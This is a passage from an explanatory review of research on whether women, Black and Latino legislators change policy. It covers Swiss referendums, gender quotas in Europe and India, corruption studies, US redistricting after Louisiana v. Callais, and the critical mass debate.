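Switzerland allows an unusually direct test of whether such differences affect votes, because citizens vote in referendums on proposals their legislators have already voted on, and surveys after each referendum ask people how they voted. Researchers matched 47,527 votes by 777 legislators with 234 referendums held between 1996 and 2022. Women's and men's support for a proposal differed by 5.7 percentage points on average. In 20 of the referendums, most women and most men voted on opposite sides.

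Swiss women legislators voted more closely in line with women voters than male legislators did, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how each party had told its members to vote. Women legislators more often belong to left-wing parties, whose policies women voters also tend to prefer. A quota that changed the sex of legislators but not the number of seats each party held would therefore have made little difference to most of these votes.

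The exception was social policy, the subject of 102 of the referendums. When women voters' support for a proposal was 10 percentage points higher, the probability that a woman legislator voted for it rose by about 2.3 points more than a man's did. In a 200-seat chamber, 80 women would respond to such a rise with about two more yes votes than 80 otherwise similar men from the same parties, which could change the result only if the vote was very close.

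### Bills and amendments

Legislators have more freedom to propose laws than to pass them. Carrer and De Masi (2024), in *Municipal-level Gender Norms*, studied bills in Italy's lower house from 1987 to 2022. On average, women sponsored 6.55 bills on women's issues, 4.16 more than men.

Women legislators born in the third of Italian towns with the most conservative views on women's roles sponsored about one fewer bill on women's issues than other women did, a difference equal to roughly a quarter of the gap between women and men. Carrer and De Masi estimated each town's views from data on which topics interested its Facebook users. An interest in motherhood could go with either traditional or progressive views, so they first trained a statistical model on regions, where surveys had asked about gender roles directly, and then applied it to towns.

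The difference remained when Carrer and De Masi compared women from the same party or electoral district in the same parliament, so party policy and local voters are unlikely to explain it. The pattern did not appear among male legislators or in women's bills on other subjects. Facebook users' interests may not reflect what a town was like when an older legislator grew up there, but the effect was larger among younger politicians, for whom the measure should be more accurate. A party could therefore meet a quota and still change its agenda less than expected, depending on which women it picked.

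In France, Lippmann examined more than 300,000 amendments from 2001 to 2017. Women who had narrowly beaten a man for a seat in the lower house were twice as likely to propose amendments on women's issues as men who had narrowly beaten a woman. The gap between the sexes was largest on this subject, followed by health and children. Men were more active on military matters.

Women may not always choose these subjects freely. Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca cite work by Heath, Schwindt-Bayer and Taylor-Robinson which suggests that legislatures dominated by men may leave women little else to work on. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when all French legislators had discretionary funds to give away, from 2012 to 2017, women were two to three times as likely as men to give some to projects or associations concerned with women's issues.

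Some of these proposals become law. French legislative records from 1993 to 2022 show that women's amendments passed more often than men's. Women also proposed fewer amendments meant only to obstruct a bill, so their higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean they were more persuasive.

### Laws, budgets and infant deaths

Weeks found that governments in European countries with gender quotas tended to adopt more policies that help mothers stay in paid work as women's share of seats rose. Across a wider range of countries, Clayton and Zetterberg (2018) found that governments spend more on health where women hold more seats, and Koch and Fulton found that they spend less on defence.

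Together, these two results suggest that women legislators shift spending from the military to health care, although a country that feels safe may need fewer weapons and also be readier to elect women. Comparisons of maternal deaths before and after a quota are also unreliable where the quota came at the end of a war, since peace alone can make childbirth safer. Bhalotra and colleagues found that women politicians in 22 developing countries were more likely than men to prioritize policies that reduce maternal deaths.

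Research on Indian state assemblies, which had no reserved seats for women at the time, deals with this problem by using close elections. Clots-Figueras (2011) estimated how the share of women in an assembly affected a state's budget, using only the differences in that share that came from close races between a woman and a man. Suppose two states each have ten such races, and women win seven in one state and three in the other. One assembly then has four more women than the other by chance, regardless of what voters in the two states think of women in general.

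Women legislators led states to spend more on health and education, but their priorities differed by social position. Women from poorer and lower-caste backgrounds favoured health, early schooling and land reform. Women from higher castes reduced social spending, opposed land reform and favoured the later stages of education. An average for all women would not show these differences, and a quota's effect on the poor could depend on which women it brought into the legislature.

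Bhalotra and Clots-Figueras (2014) used the same approach to study infant deaths. Women legislators were more likely than men to invest in care during pregnancy and early childhood, and infant mortality fell significantly as a result. This held regardless of the women's social position. Marshall's objection to close elections applies here too, but few other studies trace the effect of a legislator's sex through state services to child survival.

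### Unchanged budgets in richer countries

Studies of local government in the United States and Europe have mostly found no effect on spending from electing women. Ferreira and Gyourko found that the sex of an American city's mayor did not affect the size of government, how the city divided its budget, municipal employment or crime rates. A mayor usually has more say over the budget than a single councillor, so a lack of formal power is not an obvious explanation.

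Bagues and Campa studied Spain's list quota for local elections by comparing municipalities on either side of its population cut-off. The quota brought more women onto councils but did not change the amount or mix of spending, and councils spent no more on the issues women cared about most. A lack of power may help explain this. After three elections under the quota, women were still not reaching influential posts such as mayor or party leader, so parties had perhaps given them seats without much influence.

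The Italian reform raised women's share of seats by 18 percentage points and did not change the structure of spending either, so having too few women might not explain the null results. In Norway, Geys and Sørensen studied a quota for municipal executive boards, which are closer to the centre of power than ordinary council seats. They compared municipalities where the quota greatly increased the number of women with those where the number changed little, and found no effect on spending patterns.

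Italian mayors no longer seem to be an exception. In a study published in 2022, Casarico, Lattanzio and Profeta found no significant differences between women and men mayors in spending or revenue. Their 2019 version had reported that women spent more and raised more revenue, according to Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca.

### Child care in Bavaria

Budget totals can miss changes that matter to families. Suppose a town spends €20 million a year and adds 10 child-care places at €10,000 each. Ten families benefit, but the budget grows by only 0.5%, which most studies could not distinguish from chance. If the town paid for the places by cutting something else in the same part of the budget, the total would not change.

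In *Women in Political Bodies as Policymakers*, Baskaran and Hessami counted child-care places in the German state of Bavaria. In council elections there, people can vote for individual candidates on a party's list, and those with the most votes take the party's seats. If a party wins five seats, the fifth may go to a woman who finished just ahead of a man, or to a man who finished just ahead of a woman. Comparing the two kinds of council shows the effect of one additional woman when the party's number of seats stays the same.

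Councils where a woman won the last seat expanded public child care 40 to 50% faster than those where a man did, but spending patterns did not change. Council minutes show that these councils also discussed child care more often and that the other women on them spoke up more. One member can therefore influence a council well beyond her own vote, at least when the council is small enough for everyone to hear her.

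More detailed measures do not always show an effect, however. Carozzi and Gago found that Spanish local governments led by women did no more than those led by men to support services such as preschools, long-term care and help with combining work and family life. One possible reason why Bavaria differed from Spain is that Bavarian towns were already adding child-care places, so a new councillor only had to speed up a policy that others accepted. Bavarian voters had also chosen these women individually, which may have given them more standing with colleagues than women whose places depended on party leaders.

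### Are the effects larger in poorer countries?

Hessami and Lopes da Fonseca conclude that women politicians have improved public services in developing countries, especially health and education, but have not changed spending patterns in developed ones. They suggest that rich countries already spend so much on schools, health and welfare that electing a few more women makes little difference to total spending. A state with few antenatal clinics has more to gain from a legislator who wants to build them.

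The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because almost all the developing-country studies of services in their review that used chance or a quota to isolate the effect come from India. The Indian studies cover state legislators chosen in close elections and village presidents in reserved seats, while most of the European studies cover councillors who entered through list quotas. Differences in the offices and in how women reached them could explain the results just as well as differences in income. The Indian studies also measured services and health more often than the European ones, and when Baskaran and Hessami did the same in Bavaria, they found an effect in a rich country too.

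The contrast weakened further when Green and colleagues' large study of Indian villages, described earlier, found almost no effect on public works. A convincing test would measure the same services under the same kind of quota in both rich and poor countries, and nobody has yet done this on a large scale.

### Corruption

A 2026 meta-analysis combined 588 estimates from 57 studies, 49 of which compare countries, to examine whether governments with more women are less corrupt. On average, more women went with less corruption, but the correlation was −0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in corruption.

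The relationship between women's share of parliament and corruption was stronger in studies that did not control for lasting differences between countries, such as culture and history. Suppose Denmark always has many women in parliament and little corruption, while another country always has few women and a lot of corruption. Comparing the two produces a strong relationship even if changing the number of women would not affect corruption in either. Studies with these controls test whether corruption falls within a country as its share of women rises, and they found a weaker relationship. Part of the average relationship across studies therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between countries that elect many women and countries that elect few.

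The relationship was also stronger for perceptions of corruption than for more objective measures such as audits and convictions. People may assume that a government with more women is less corrupt, however its members behave. Quotas had a weaker relationship with corruption than women's share of seats did. Smaller studies tended to find that women reduce corruption, which may mean that some contrary results were never reported. However, published and unpublished studies did not differ significantly.

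Peveri and Tricaud (2026), in *Do Female Leaders Reduce Corruption?*, found no effect of electing a female mayor on corruption in Brazil. Some of the best evidence that women reduce corruption had come from Brazil, where Brollo and Troiano compared mayors who won close races between a woman and a man. They used audits of municipalities that the government had selected at random, and found less corruption under women. Peveri and Tricaud repeated the comparison with two decades of elections, and added two measures of corruption: legal penalties and a score predicted from municipal budgets.

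The earlier result appeared only in the small group of municipalities that the government had audited in the first terms. In that group, the women and men who narrowly won differed sharply in how often they were incumbents. Peveri and Tricaud conclude that the earlier studies probably measured the effect of incumbency on corruption.

Results from India are mixed. Beaman and colleagues found that villagers were less likely to pay bribes for benefits or a water connection where the presidency was reserved for a woman. Afridi and colleagues found more irregularities in public programmes early in these women's terms, which they attributed to inexperience. If so, training might help, and the problem should fade as the women learn the job.

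### India extends reservation to parliament

India is now close to reserving a third of the seats in its national and state legislatures for women. Parliament approved the principle in 2023, but the reservation could not take effect until after a new census and a redrawing of constituencies, as Basu (2026) explains in *What the one-third women's reservation means*. In 2026 the government proposed a constitutional amendment to reserve the seats in time for the 2029 elections. Its first attempt failed in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, and its second succeeded nearly eight months later, according to Outlook India's *Women’s Reservation Package Moves To States After Parliament Clears Bills*.

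The Lok Sabha passed the new amendment on 1 December 2026, and the upper house followed on 3 December by 177 votes to 65, according to The New Indian Express' *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked to women's reservation* (2026). At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures must also approve it before the president can sign it. Four states, Assam, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Manipur, had done so by the afternoon of 7 December, according to Amar Ujala's *महिला आरक्षण-परिसीमन* (2026). The Hitavada's *States set to ratify women’s quota, delimitation bills* (2026) reported that Rajasthan's assembly was due to meet on 9 December and those of Sikkim and Goa on 11 December.

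The plan would also enlarge the Lok Sabha by half, from 543 seats to about 815, within a new legal maximum of 850. This makes the plan easier for male politicians to accept, because reserving a third of the seats would still leave about 543 open to men, as many as before. In Sweden, the Social Democrats' quota improved the quality of male councillors by pushing out weaker men. The Indian plan would put far less pressure on parties to drop weaker men.

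The law reserves for women a third of the seats already set aside for scheduled castes and tribes. Basu asks whether women from different social backgrounds will have a fair chance at the rest. The shift towards upper castes under Delhi's city council quota gives some reason for concern. The government must also decide which constituencies to reserve and how to rotate them. Those decisions will affect how easily a woman who wins a reserved seat in 2029 can defend it.

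## Black and Latino legislators in the United States

Unlike India, which reserves seats for scheduled castes and tribes, the United States does not reserve seats in Congress for racial minorities. Many Black and Latino members instead come from majority-minority districts, where a racial or language minority makes up most of the voters. These members can win with the support of their own group, whereas scheduled-caste legislators in India always need votes from other castes.

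A legislator can help individual members of a group, put the group's concerns on the agenda, and vote for its interests. In studies of American legislators, race most clearly affects whom they help. It also affects which issues they raise, though often only slightly. Their votes depend heavily on their party, and therefore on how states draw their districts.

### Who gets an answer

For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) emailed 4,859 state legislators in 44 states in October 2008 to ask for help registering to vote. Each legislator received one email, randomly signed Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson. Almost all Americans named Jake are white, and almost all named DeShawn are Black. The researchers counted any reply that arrived by election day.

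When the email did not mention a party, legislators answered 60.5% of Jake's messages and 55.3% of DeShawn's. White Democrats were 6.8 percentage points less likely to answer DeShawn than Jake, and white Republicans were 7.6 points less likely. Democrats from racial and ethnic minorities were 16.5 points more likely to answer DeShawn than Jake.

Republicans might have ignored DeShawn because they assumed a Black voter would be a Democrat. To test this, some emails asked about voting in Democratic or Republican primaries. Republicans' bias against DeShawn was 8.1 points when the email gave no sign of party and 4.8 points when it did, so assumptions about party may explain part of the bias, but the drop was not statistically significant. Across all legislators combined, there was no sign of a racial gap when the email named a party.

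Butler and Broockman grouped Latino legislators with Black, Asian-American, Arab-American and Native American legislators, so their result for minority legislators is weak evidence about Latinos in particular. The difference between minority and white legislators could still be due to differences between their districts. The number of Black voters is an unlikely explanation, however, because white legislators treated DeShawn much the same whatever the racial make-up of their districts.

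### When no votes are at stake

*Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated To Advance Blacks' Interests* (Broockman, 2013) used an experiment to test whether Black legislators help Black constituents only because they need their votes. The idea came from a Black legislator who told Broockman he could prove he had other reasons, because he answered letters from Black people outside his district and his white colleagues did not.

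In November 2010, Broockman emailed all 6,928 US state legislators under the name Tyrone Washington, which strongly suggests a Black man. Tyrone wrote that he had lost his job and asked how to get unemployment benefits. Broockman randomly varied whether Tyrone claimed to live in the legislator's district or in a distant city in the same state.

In a simplified version of Broockman's notation, a legislator's motivation to answer a constituent is E + I, where E is the expected electoral reward and I is the wish to help. If the sender lives outside the district, the motivation becomes βE + I, with β below 1. The wish to help is the same, so any fall in replies must come from the smaller electoral reward. Legislators who care mainly about votes should stop answering, while those who care mainly about helping should continue.

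After exclusions, such as emails that bounced, 5,593 legislators remained, of whom 364 were Black. The reply rates below follow from Broockman's main regression.

| Legislators | Replies when Tyrone lived in the district | Replies when he lived far away | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 46.4% | 31.7% | 14.7 points |
| All others | 56.1% | 28.6% | 27.5 points |

Distance mattered much less to Black legislators, but their reply rate to distant senders was only about 3 percentage points higher than that of other legislators. Most of the difference in the effect of distance comes from Black legislators replying less often to their own constituents. Broockman attributes this lower rate to other differences between the groups and assumes, based on earlier research, that Black legislators are at least as keen overall to help Black people. If they are, and votes matter less to them, then their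 wish to help for reasons other than votes must be stronger.

A narrower comparison relies less on that assumption. Broockman matched Black legislators with non-Black legislators of the same party whose districts had similar incomes and shares of Black residents. In this sample of 717, both groups answered their own constituents at similar rates, but when emails came from people living far away, the response rate fell by 18.5 percentage points more among non-Black legislators.

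Black legislators might also have answered distant emails because they hoped to run for statewide office. But the result held in states where Barack Obama had won less than 45% of the vote in 2008 and a Black Democrat had little chance of winning such an office. A more serious limitation is that the experiment had no white sender to compare with Tyrone, because there were too few Black legislators to divide into four groups. Black legislators may be more willing to help any stranger, or anyone out of work. Broockman found that Democrats were no more likely than Republicans to answer the distant emails, which is evidence against general sympathy for the unemployed as the explanation.

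### Letters to federal agencies

Pressing a government agency can take a legislator more effort than answering an email, and it may change the agency's decision. In *Descriptive and Substantive Representation in Congress* (2019), Lowande, Ritchie and Lauterbach used freedom of information requests to collect 88,000 records of members of Congress contacting 15 federal agencies. From the agencies' descriptions of these contacts, they recorded whether each member had intervened at least once in a two-year Congress on behalf of women, racial or ethnic minorities, or veterans.

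About 30% of members intervened for a racial or ethnic minority. Members from minorities were about 9 percentage points more likely to do so than white members whose districts had similar political views. The difference was 6 points (95% interval about −2 to 14) after adjusting instead for the district's share of white residents, and about 10 points when members were matched with similar colleagues. These estimates combine Black, Latino and other minority members. By the researchers' calculations, the study had little power to detect realistic differences by race, so the statistically significant estimates may be too large.

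Minority members may intervene more because they receive more requests. In Maryland, some districts have both Black and white representatives, so a researcher could invite residents of the same district to contact one or the other. Black residents were twice as willing to contact a Black representative, according to Demos, an American think tank. Lowande and colleagues therefore removed contacts about individual cases, such as discrimination complaints, and looked only at more general ones about laws and programmes. Minority members still intervened more often, so constituents' requests are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

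The results for veterans suggest that experience matters as well as group membership. Members who had served on active duty were about 7 points more likely to intervene for veterans, but those who had served only in the reserves or the National Guard did not differ meaningfully from members who had never served.

### Bills and hearings

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars organisations that discriminate from receiving federal money, but Minta describes how federal agencies stalled its enforcement. Members of Congress can question officials about such failures in committee hearings. Lowande and colleagues cite Minta's 2009 and 2011 studies, among others, for the finding that Black members take part more than white members in committee work on issues important to Black Americans. Few voters follow these hearings, and Broockman notes that Minta therefore treats attendance as a sign of commitment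 rather than an attempt to win votes.

Studies by Haynie and by Tate found that Black legislators also introduce more bills on these issues. Bratton's 2006 study of state legislatures found the same for Latino legislators and issues important to Latinos. But the differences are often small. Members may hold back because bills and hearings are public, and a Black member who also needs white votes may not want to seem to favour Black voters.

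Party leaders have more control over votes than over bills, and they avoid scheduling votes that would split their party along racial lines. For Latino members in particular, it is unclear how much voting differs after accounting for party. Lowande and colleagues cite Hero and Tolbert's 1995 study of Latinos in the House of Representatives to support the view that party and district dominate voting. But they also cite Fraga and colleagues' 2007 research in four states, which concluded that Latino legislators voted differently from white ones. If a Latino Democrat replaces a white Republican, most of the change in votes may come from party.

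### City councils

Minority members might have more influence on a city council, which is small and decides local spending directly. Browning, Marshall and Tabb reported in 1984 that cities with minority councillors set up police review boards, appointed more minority residents to commissions and gave more work to minority contractors. But cities that elect minority councillors may differ from others in ways that also produce these policies.

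Beach and Jones (2017) used close elections in California to address this problem. They found that councils spent less on public goods when an election made them more ethnically diverse, especially in segregated and unequal cities. They attribute the fall to disagreement. If each councillor wants a different project and no project has majority support, the council may not fund any.

Minority residents do not necessarily lose out when total spending falls. In later work on California, Beach and different co-authors found that after a non-white candidate narrowly won a council seat, house prices rose more in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. This suggests those neighbourhoods became more attractive, although higher prices benefit owners and may hurt tenants. Marshall's objection to using close elections as evidence applies to both findings.

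### More Black members or more votes?

District boundaries that help a Black candidate win one seat also determine how many Black voters remain in neighboring districts. In *Do Majority-Minority Districts Maximize Substantive Black Representation in Congress?*, Cameron, Epstein and O'Halloran (1996) asked which boundaries would produce the most votes in Congress for Black Americans' interests.

A coalition of civil rights groups scored members of the 1993–94 Congress on 14 votes. Black Democrats averaged 99 out of 100. Other Democrats averaged 90 outside the South, but 62 in the southern districts subject to special federal supervision under the Voting Rights Act. Republicans outside the Northeast averaged 19. The only Black Republican, Gary Franks of Connecticut, scored 21, much like other Republicans from his region.

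Within each of these groups, members with more Black voters in their districts voted much like those with fewer. Black voters influenced how their districts' members voted mainly by changing which kind of member won.

A hypothetical southern state has three equal districts, and 25% of its adults are Black. The table applies Cameron and colleagues' estimated election probabilities and average scores to three possible maps of the state.

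| Black share of adults in each district | Expected Black Democrats | Expected Republicans | Average civil rights score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.00 | 0.46 | 55 |
| 47%, 14%, 14% | 0.95 | 0.74 | 63 |
| 75%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.44 | 54 |

Spreading Black voters evenly usually elects three white Democrats, who support civil rights only moderately. Making one district 47% Black almost guarantees a Black member and leaves enough Black voters elsewhere to give white Democrats a good chance. Moving all the remaining Black voters into that district adds only 0.05 expected Black members, but adds 0.7 expected Republicans and lowers the average score by 9 points.

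Outside the South, by contrast, white Democrats already scored about 90, so electing a Black Democrat instead added little. The best map there spread Black voters evenly across districts.

Lublin (1999), in *Racial Redistricting and African-American Representation*, replied that majority-minority districts were still vital for electing Black members, and that the trade-off was larger in the South than in the North. Lublin mainly criticized Cameron and colleagues for ignoring Latino voters. A Black candidate who wins in a district that is 40% Black and 20% Latino may have needed Latino votes, and so might lose in a district that is 40% Black and 60% white.

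Grose (2005), in *Disentangling Constituency and Legislator Effects in Legislative Representation*, found that a legislator's own race also affects votes. In Congress from 1995 to 2000, Black members represented Black constituents better in roll-call votes, even after accounting for party and the district's Black population. The civil rights scores also leave out bills, hearings and help for individual constituents. A map with a slightly lower average score might still serve Black residents better if it leads to the election of another Black member.

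### What happened after 1990

In 1982 Congress amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit rules with discriminatory results, whatever their intent. After the 1990 census, the Justice Department pressed southern states to create more majority-minority districts, and the number of majority-Black districts in the South rose from 6 to 20. Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, and many people partly blamed the new districts. Cameron and colleagues cite one estimate that the districts lost Democrats about six seats.

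Washington (2011), in *Do Majority Black Districts Limit Blacks’ Representation?*, objected that such research often looks at individual districts, when the question is what happens to a state's whole delegation. The research also often lacks a comparison with states that did not create majority-minority districts, where Republicans may have gained anyway. Washington compared southern states under strong federal pressure to create these districts with those under less pressure, over the ten years before and after the redistricting.

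The states under pressure elected significantly more Black members. They did not elect significantly more Republicans, and their delegations did not become more conservative, either overall or on the issues of most concern to Black voters. If anything, they moved slightly to the left. Washington found similar results for majority-Latino districts in the Southwest. Because the South has few states to compare, her results don't rule out a modest Republican gain or shift to the right, but they don't support the claim that the new districts gave Republicans control of the House.

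One reason may be that politicians draw most maps to help their own party. In a state with 180 Republican and 120 Democratic voters in three equal districts, a Republican mapmaker can put 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats in each and win all three seats. If the law requires a district with a Black, Democratic majority, Republicans have to give up one seat. A Democratic mapmaker can meet the same requirement with little loss to the party by adding committed Republicans to that district, but too few to win it, so that their votes are wasted.

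### Louisiana v. Callais

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to require majority-minority districts. Louisiana, which has six House seats, had drawn a second majority-minority district after voters and civil rights groups sued. The court ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais* that this district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The vote was 6–3, according to PBS Wisconsin.

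From 1986, people challenging a map had to show that a minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, that its members voted alike, and that white voters usually defeated its candidates. They also had to show that, overall, the political process was not equally open to the minority. They must now provide evidence that strongly suggests intentional racial discrimination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). Their alternative map must serve the state's political aims as well as the original did, without using race as a criterion. They must also show that party does not explain why Black and white voters choose different candidates.

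Proving a racial motive for a district map is difficult in states where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans. A Republican legislature that splits a Black community between districts can say that it wanted to weaken Democrats, which federal law allows. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in a dissent that proving a racial motive would be nearly impossible.

Some states redrew their maps before the November 2026 elections, but the number of Black House members fell less than many had feared. NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026) counted 60 Black members in the incoming House, including nonvoting members, down from 63. Retirements and campaigns for other offices contributed to the decline. Black members also lost some districts in Texas and Florida because of new maps, and Cleo Fields, who represented the Louisiana district that the court struck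 down, did not run again.

Democrats' strong results elsewhere made up for some of these losses. In Alabama, Shomari Figures kept his seat after Republicans redrew it, although a lower court had found that the new boundaries gave Black voters' preferred candidates no chance. In North Carolina, two Black Democrats won districts that white Republicans had long held.

An election with high Black turnout and a national swing to the Democrats is a poor guide to the ruling's lasting effect. Cameron and colleagues found that less concentrated districts could sometimes produce more support for civil rights, but they assumed the mapmaker wanted that support. A Republican legislature no longer bound by the old requirement can spread Black voters too thinly to elect either a Black member or a white Democrat. Most filing deadlines for 2026 had passed when the court ruled, so more states may redraw their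 maps for 2028. All states with more than one House seat will have to revisit theirs after the 2030 census.

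## Does it take a critical mass, or a few committed members?

Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black senator when she persuaded the Senate to reverse its vote on the Confederate flag patent. Such cases are exceptions according to critical mass theory, in which members of a minority change decisions only once their share of a body passes some threshold. Advocates of more women in politics usually put that threshold at about 30%. If they are right, a quota that raises women's share of seats from 10% to 20% might achieve almost nothing, but one that raises it from 20% to 35% might achieve a great deal.

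### From a sales force to a 30% target

The idea of a critical mass grew out of Kanter's *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), which distinguished groups by the size of their minority. Her best-known case was a multinational's sales force of about 300 people, 20 of them women. She argued that many of these women's difficulties came from being so few, and that any equally small minority would face them.

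In a "skewed" group, where the minority is at most about 15%, its members become tokens. Colleagues treat them as symbols of their whole sex or race, especially when they make a mistake. Tokens are under pressure to distance themselves from others like them, which leaves them without allies. In a "tilted" group, where the minority is between 15% and about 40%, its members can form alliances and begin to influence how the group works. In a "balanced" group, a person's success depends more on other things than on sex or race.

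Dahlerup (1988) pointed out in *From a Small to a Large Minority: Women in Scandinavian Politics* that Kanter described a gradual change and did not write of a critical mass. That term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of material needed to start a chain reaction. Dahlerup also doubted that proportions alone explained women's difficulties, since male nurses are a small minority at work but often have successful careers.

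Women then held a quarter to a third of the seats in Nordic parliaments and local councils, the highest shares in the world, so a turning point at 30% should have been visible there. Dahlerup drew on interviews with 28 women politicians and on surveys of parties and councillors. Open hostility to women politicians had largely disappeared, but Dahlerup could not link this or any other change to a particular percentage. In seven municipalities around Oslo, where women averaged 20 to 30% of councillors, 51% of the women still thought people gave less weight to women's opinions. A few Nordic councils had had female majorities, but none had fundamentally changed politics. However, the interviewees were not a representative sample, and attitudes outside politics had changed while women's numbers rose.

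Dahlerup proposed studying "critical acts" instead of a critical mass, meaning acts that considerably improve a minority's position and lead to further changes. For example, women in Norway's Labour Party won quotas for the party's internal bodies in 1981 and used their new strength there to get quotas for its election lists. By 1985, women made up 42% of the party's members of parliament.

The 30% figure spread anyway. In 1990 the UN Economic and Social Council backed a goal for women to hold 30% of decision-making posts worldwide within five years, and southern African governments later adopted the same figure. In *Do Women Represent Women?* (Grey, Tremblay, Dahlerup and colleagues, 2006), a set of short essays, Dahlerup reports that 30% had become the most common level for candidate quotas. One overview of Latin American quotas attributed the choice to the belief that a critical mass is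 reached at about 30%, citing a Spanish translation of Dahlerup's 1988 article, although that article had rejected the idea. Some parties may also have chosen 30% to avoid demands for half the seats.

*Critical Mass Theory and Women's Political Representation* (Childs and Krook, 2008) found that later scholars had often misread both Kanter and Dahlerup.

### Looking for critical actors

In *Analysing Women's Substantive Representation*, Childs and Krook (2009) shift attention from women's share of seats to "critical actors", legislators who start proposals to help women or encourage others to do so, however many women serve alongside them. Critical actors can be men, and they are willing to act when few others will, even though many colleagues may share their views.

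Childs and Krook borrow this reasoning from research on how people decide whether to join a protest or campaign. Suppose five councillors all want longer nursery hours. The first will campaign alone, the second will join once one colleague is campaigning, the third once two are, and so on. Each councillor who joins brings in the next, until all five are campaigning. But if the second councillor waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first campaigns alone, even though all five still want longer hours. Two councils with equal numbers of women could therefore behave very differently.

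Researchers who take this approach ask who first raised a proposal, who joined, why they cooperated, whether opponents resisted and whether policy changed. Childs and Krook trace Britain's cut in the tax on sanitary products in 2000 to a three-year campaign by Christine McCafferty, a Labour backbencher. She put down three motions that other members could sign like petitions. The share who signed rose from 59% to 84% among Labour women and from 50% to 73% among Labour men. One of the chancellor's advisers then heard her on the radio and raised the matter with him. Childs and Krook think progress would have been highly unlikely without her. But the campaign began in discussions among Labour women soon after the 1997 election, which had doubled women's share of the House of Commons. The larger number of women may therefore have helped too.

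Critical actors can also work as a group. In 1976, 18 of the 36 Social Democratic women in Sweden's parliament defied their party's leadership by proposing an extra month of parental leave reserved for fathers. Parliament voted the proposal down, but the party added the policy to its programme later that year. The other 18 women, who counted just as much towards any critical mass, did not help draft the proposal.

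Men have also been critical actors. In 2006 an American congresswoman introduced a bill against deceptive advertising by centres that try to dissuade women from having abortions, and nine of its 11 co-sponsors were men. Khan's *Gender Quotas, Context, and Substantive Representation* cites an analysis of Serbian parliamentary speeches that found critical actors of both sexes.

One weakness of the approach is that researchers usually identify critical actors after the event. Successful campaigns leave more records than failed ones, and almost any new law has someone who pushed for it. A tougher test would be to identify likely critical actors in advance, perhaps from their record in an earlier term, and check whether policy later changed more where they sat.

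### How numbers can matter without a threshold

Even if outcomes depend entirely on critical actors, a larger group is more likely to include one. Suppose each woman elected has a 20% chance of being a critical actor, whoever else is elected. A group of three women then has about a 49% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.8³). Some proposals may need two critical actors, for instance if the rules require a seconder.

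| Women elected | Chance of at least one critical actor | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |

If one critical actor is enough, the first woman raises the chance of having one the most, and each additional woman raises it less. If two are needed, the chance of having enough rises slowly at first and fastest at around five women. A researcher with little data could mistake this pattern for a critical mass, even though no woman in this example behaves differently because of how many other women there are.

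Which women are selected matters too. If party leaders prefer loyal candidates and the chance that each woman is a critical actor falls from 20% to 5%, a group of five women has only a 23% chance of including one, about half the chance for a group of three at 20%.

Majority voting does create thresholds, but they differ from one proposal to the next. Suppose every woman in a chamber supports a bill, and so does a share m of the men. The bill passes once women's share of seats exceeds

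(0.5 − m) ÷ (1 − m)

If 30% of men support the bill, women need about 29% of the seats to pass it, close to the supposed critical mass. But they need only 9% if 45% of men support it, and 44% if 10% do. A study that averaged over many bills would probably find a gradual rise. In practice the women would also disagree among themselves, usually along party lines.

### Which pattern appears in legislatures?

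The competing views predict different relationships between women's share of seats and action on women's issues.

| View | Predicted line | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Each woman adds the same amount | Straight | Women are equally active at any share |
| Critical mass | Flat, then steep near a threshold | Each woman does more once the group is large enough |
| Critical actors | Steep at first, then flatter, if one actor is enough | Legislatures with the same share differ widely |
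| Backlash or competing priorities | Rising, then flat or falling | Men resist more, or women turn to other subjects |

*Critical Mass Theory Revisited* (Bratton 2005) tested whether women legislators avoid women's issues when they are few, using data from three American state legislatures in four years. Even where women held well under 15% of the seats, they generally sponsored more bills on women's interests than men did. They were also generally as successful as men at passing their bills, and sometimes more successful where there were very few women. This is strong evidence against the claim that women in a small minority avoid women's issues, at least when proposing laws.

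As legislatures became more balanced, the gap between women's and men's activity narrowed in two of the three states, while the legislature as a whole paid more attention to women's issues. The gap might have narrowed because women turned to other subjects or because they persuaded men. Dahlerup warns against assuming that women have an effect only while they differ from men, because the difference also disappears when women persuade their male colleagues.

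Women's influence might shrink even as their numbers grow, as debates in New Zealand's parliament suggest. In the 2006 essays, Grey analysed debates since 1970 on child care, parental leave and equal pay. Debate on child care and parental leave increased after women passed 15% of the seats in 1984. When women held about 30%, politicians, particularly men, made more hostile remarks about feminism, and from 2000 to 2005 women members less often claimed to speak for women. Growing diversity may also have contributed to that decline, since many women members now said they represented other groups. Grey found no single threshold for either the gains or the backlash. Women in the Labour Party were also more likely to speak as women than those in the conservative National Party.

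Another version of the theory predicts that women's share of seats will grow faster after some point, as the women already elected help others in. Studlar and McAllister (2002), in *Does a Critical Mass Exist?*, tested this in democracies from 1949 to 1997. One of their two measures of critical mass had no effect on women's later gains, and the other had only a small one. As Grey notes, however, few of these countries had close to 30% women, so the data provide little evidence about what happens above that level.

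MacDonald and O'Brien (2011) found critical mass effects in the United States Congress. But women held only about 16% of House seats in 2007, so any effect there cannot have depended on women holding 30% of seats.

In *Point break*, Funk, Paul and Philips examined how women's share of seats relates to government spending on education, health care and defence. They used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data at cut-off points, so they did not have to specify in advance where the relationship might bend. Women's share of seats predicted spending in all three areas, but the relationship was not a straight line and seemed to have an upper limit. In the University of Colorado Boulder's account (2021), Philips suggests that parties treat a few women as window dressing, and that women can set different priorities only when there are more of them.

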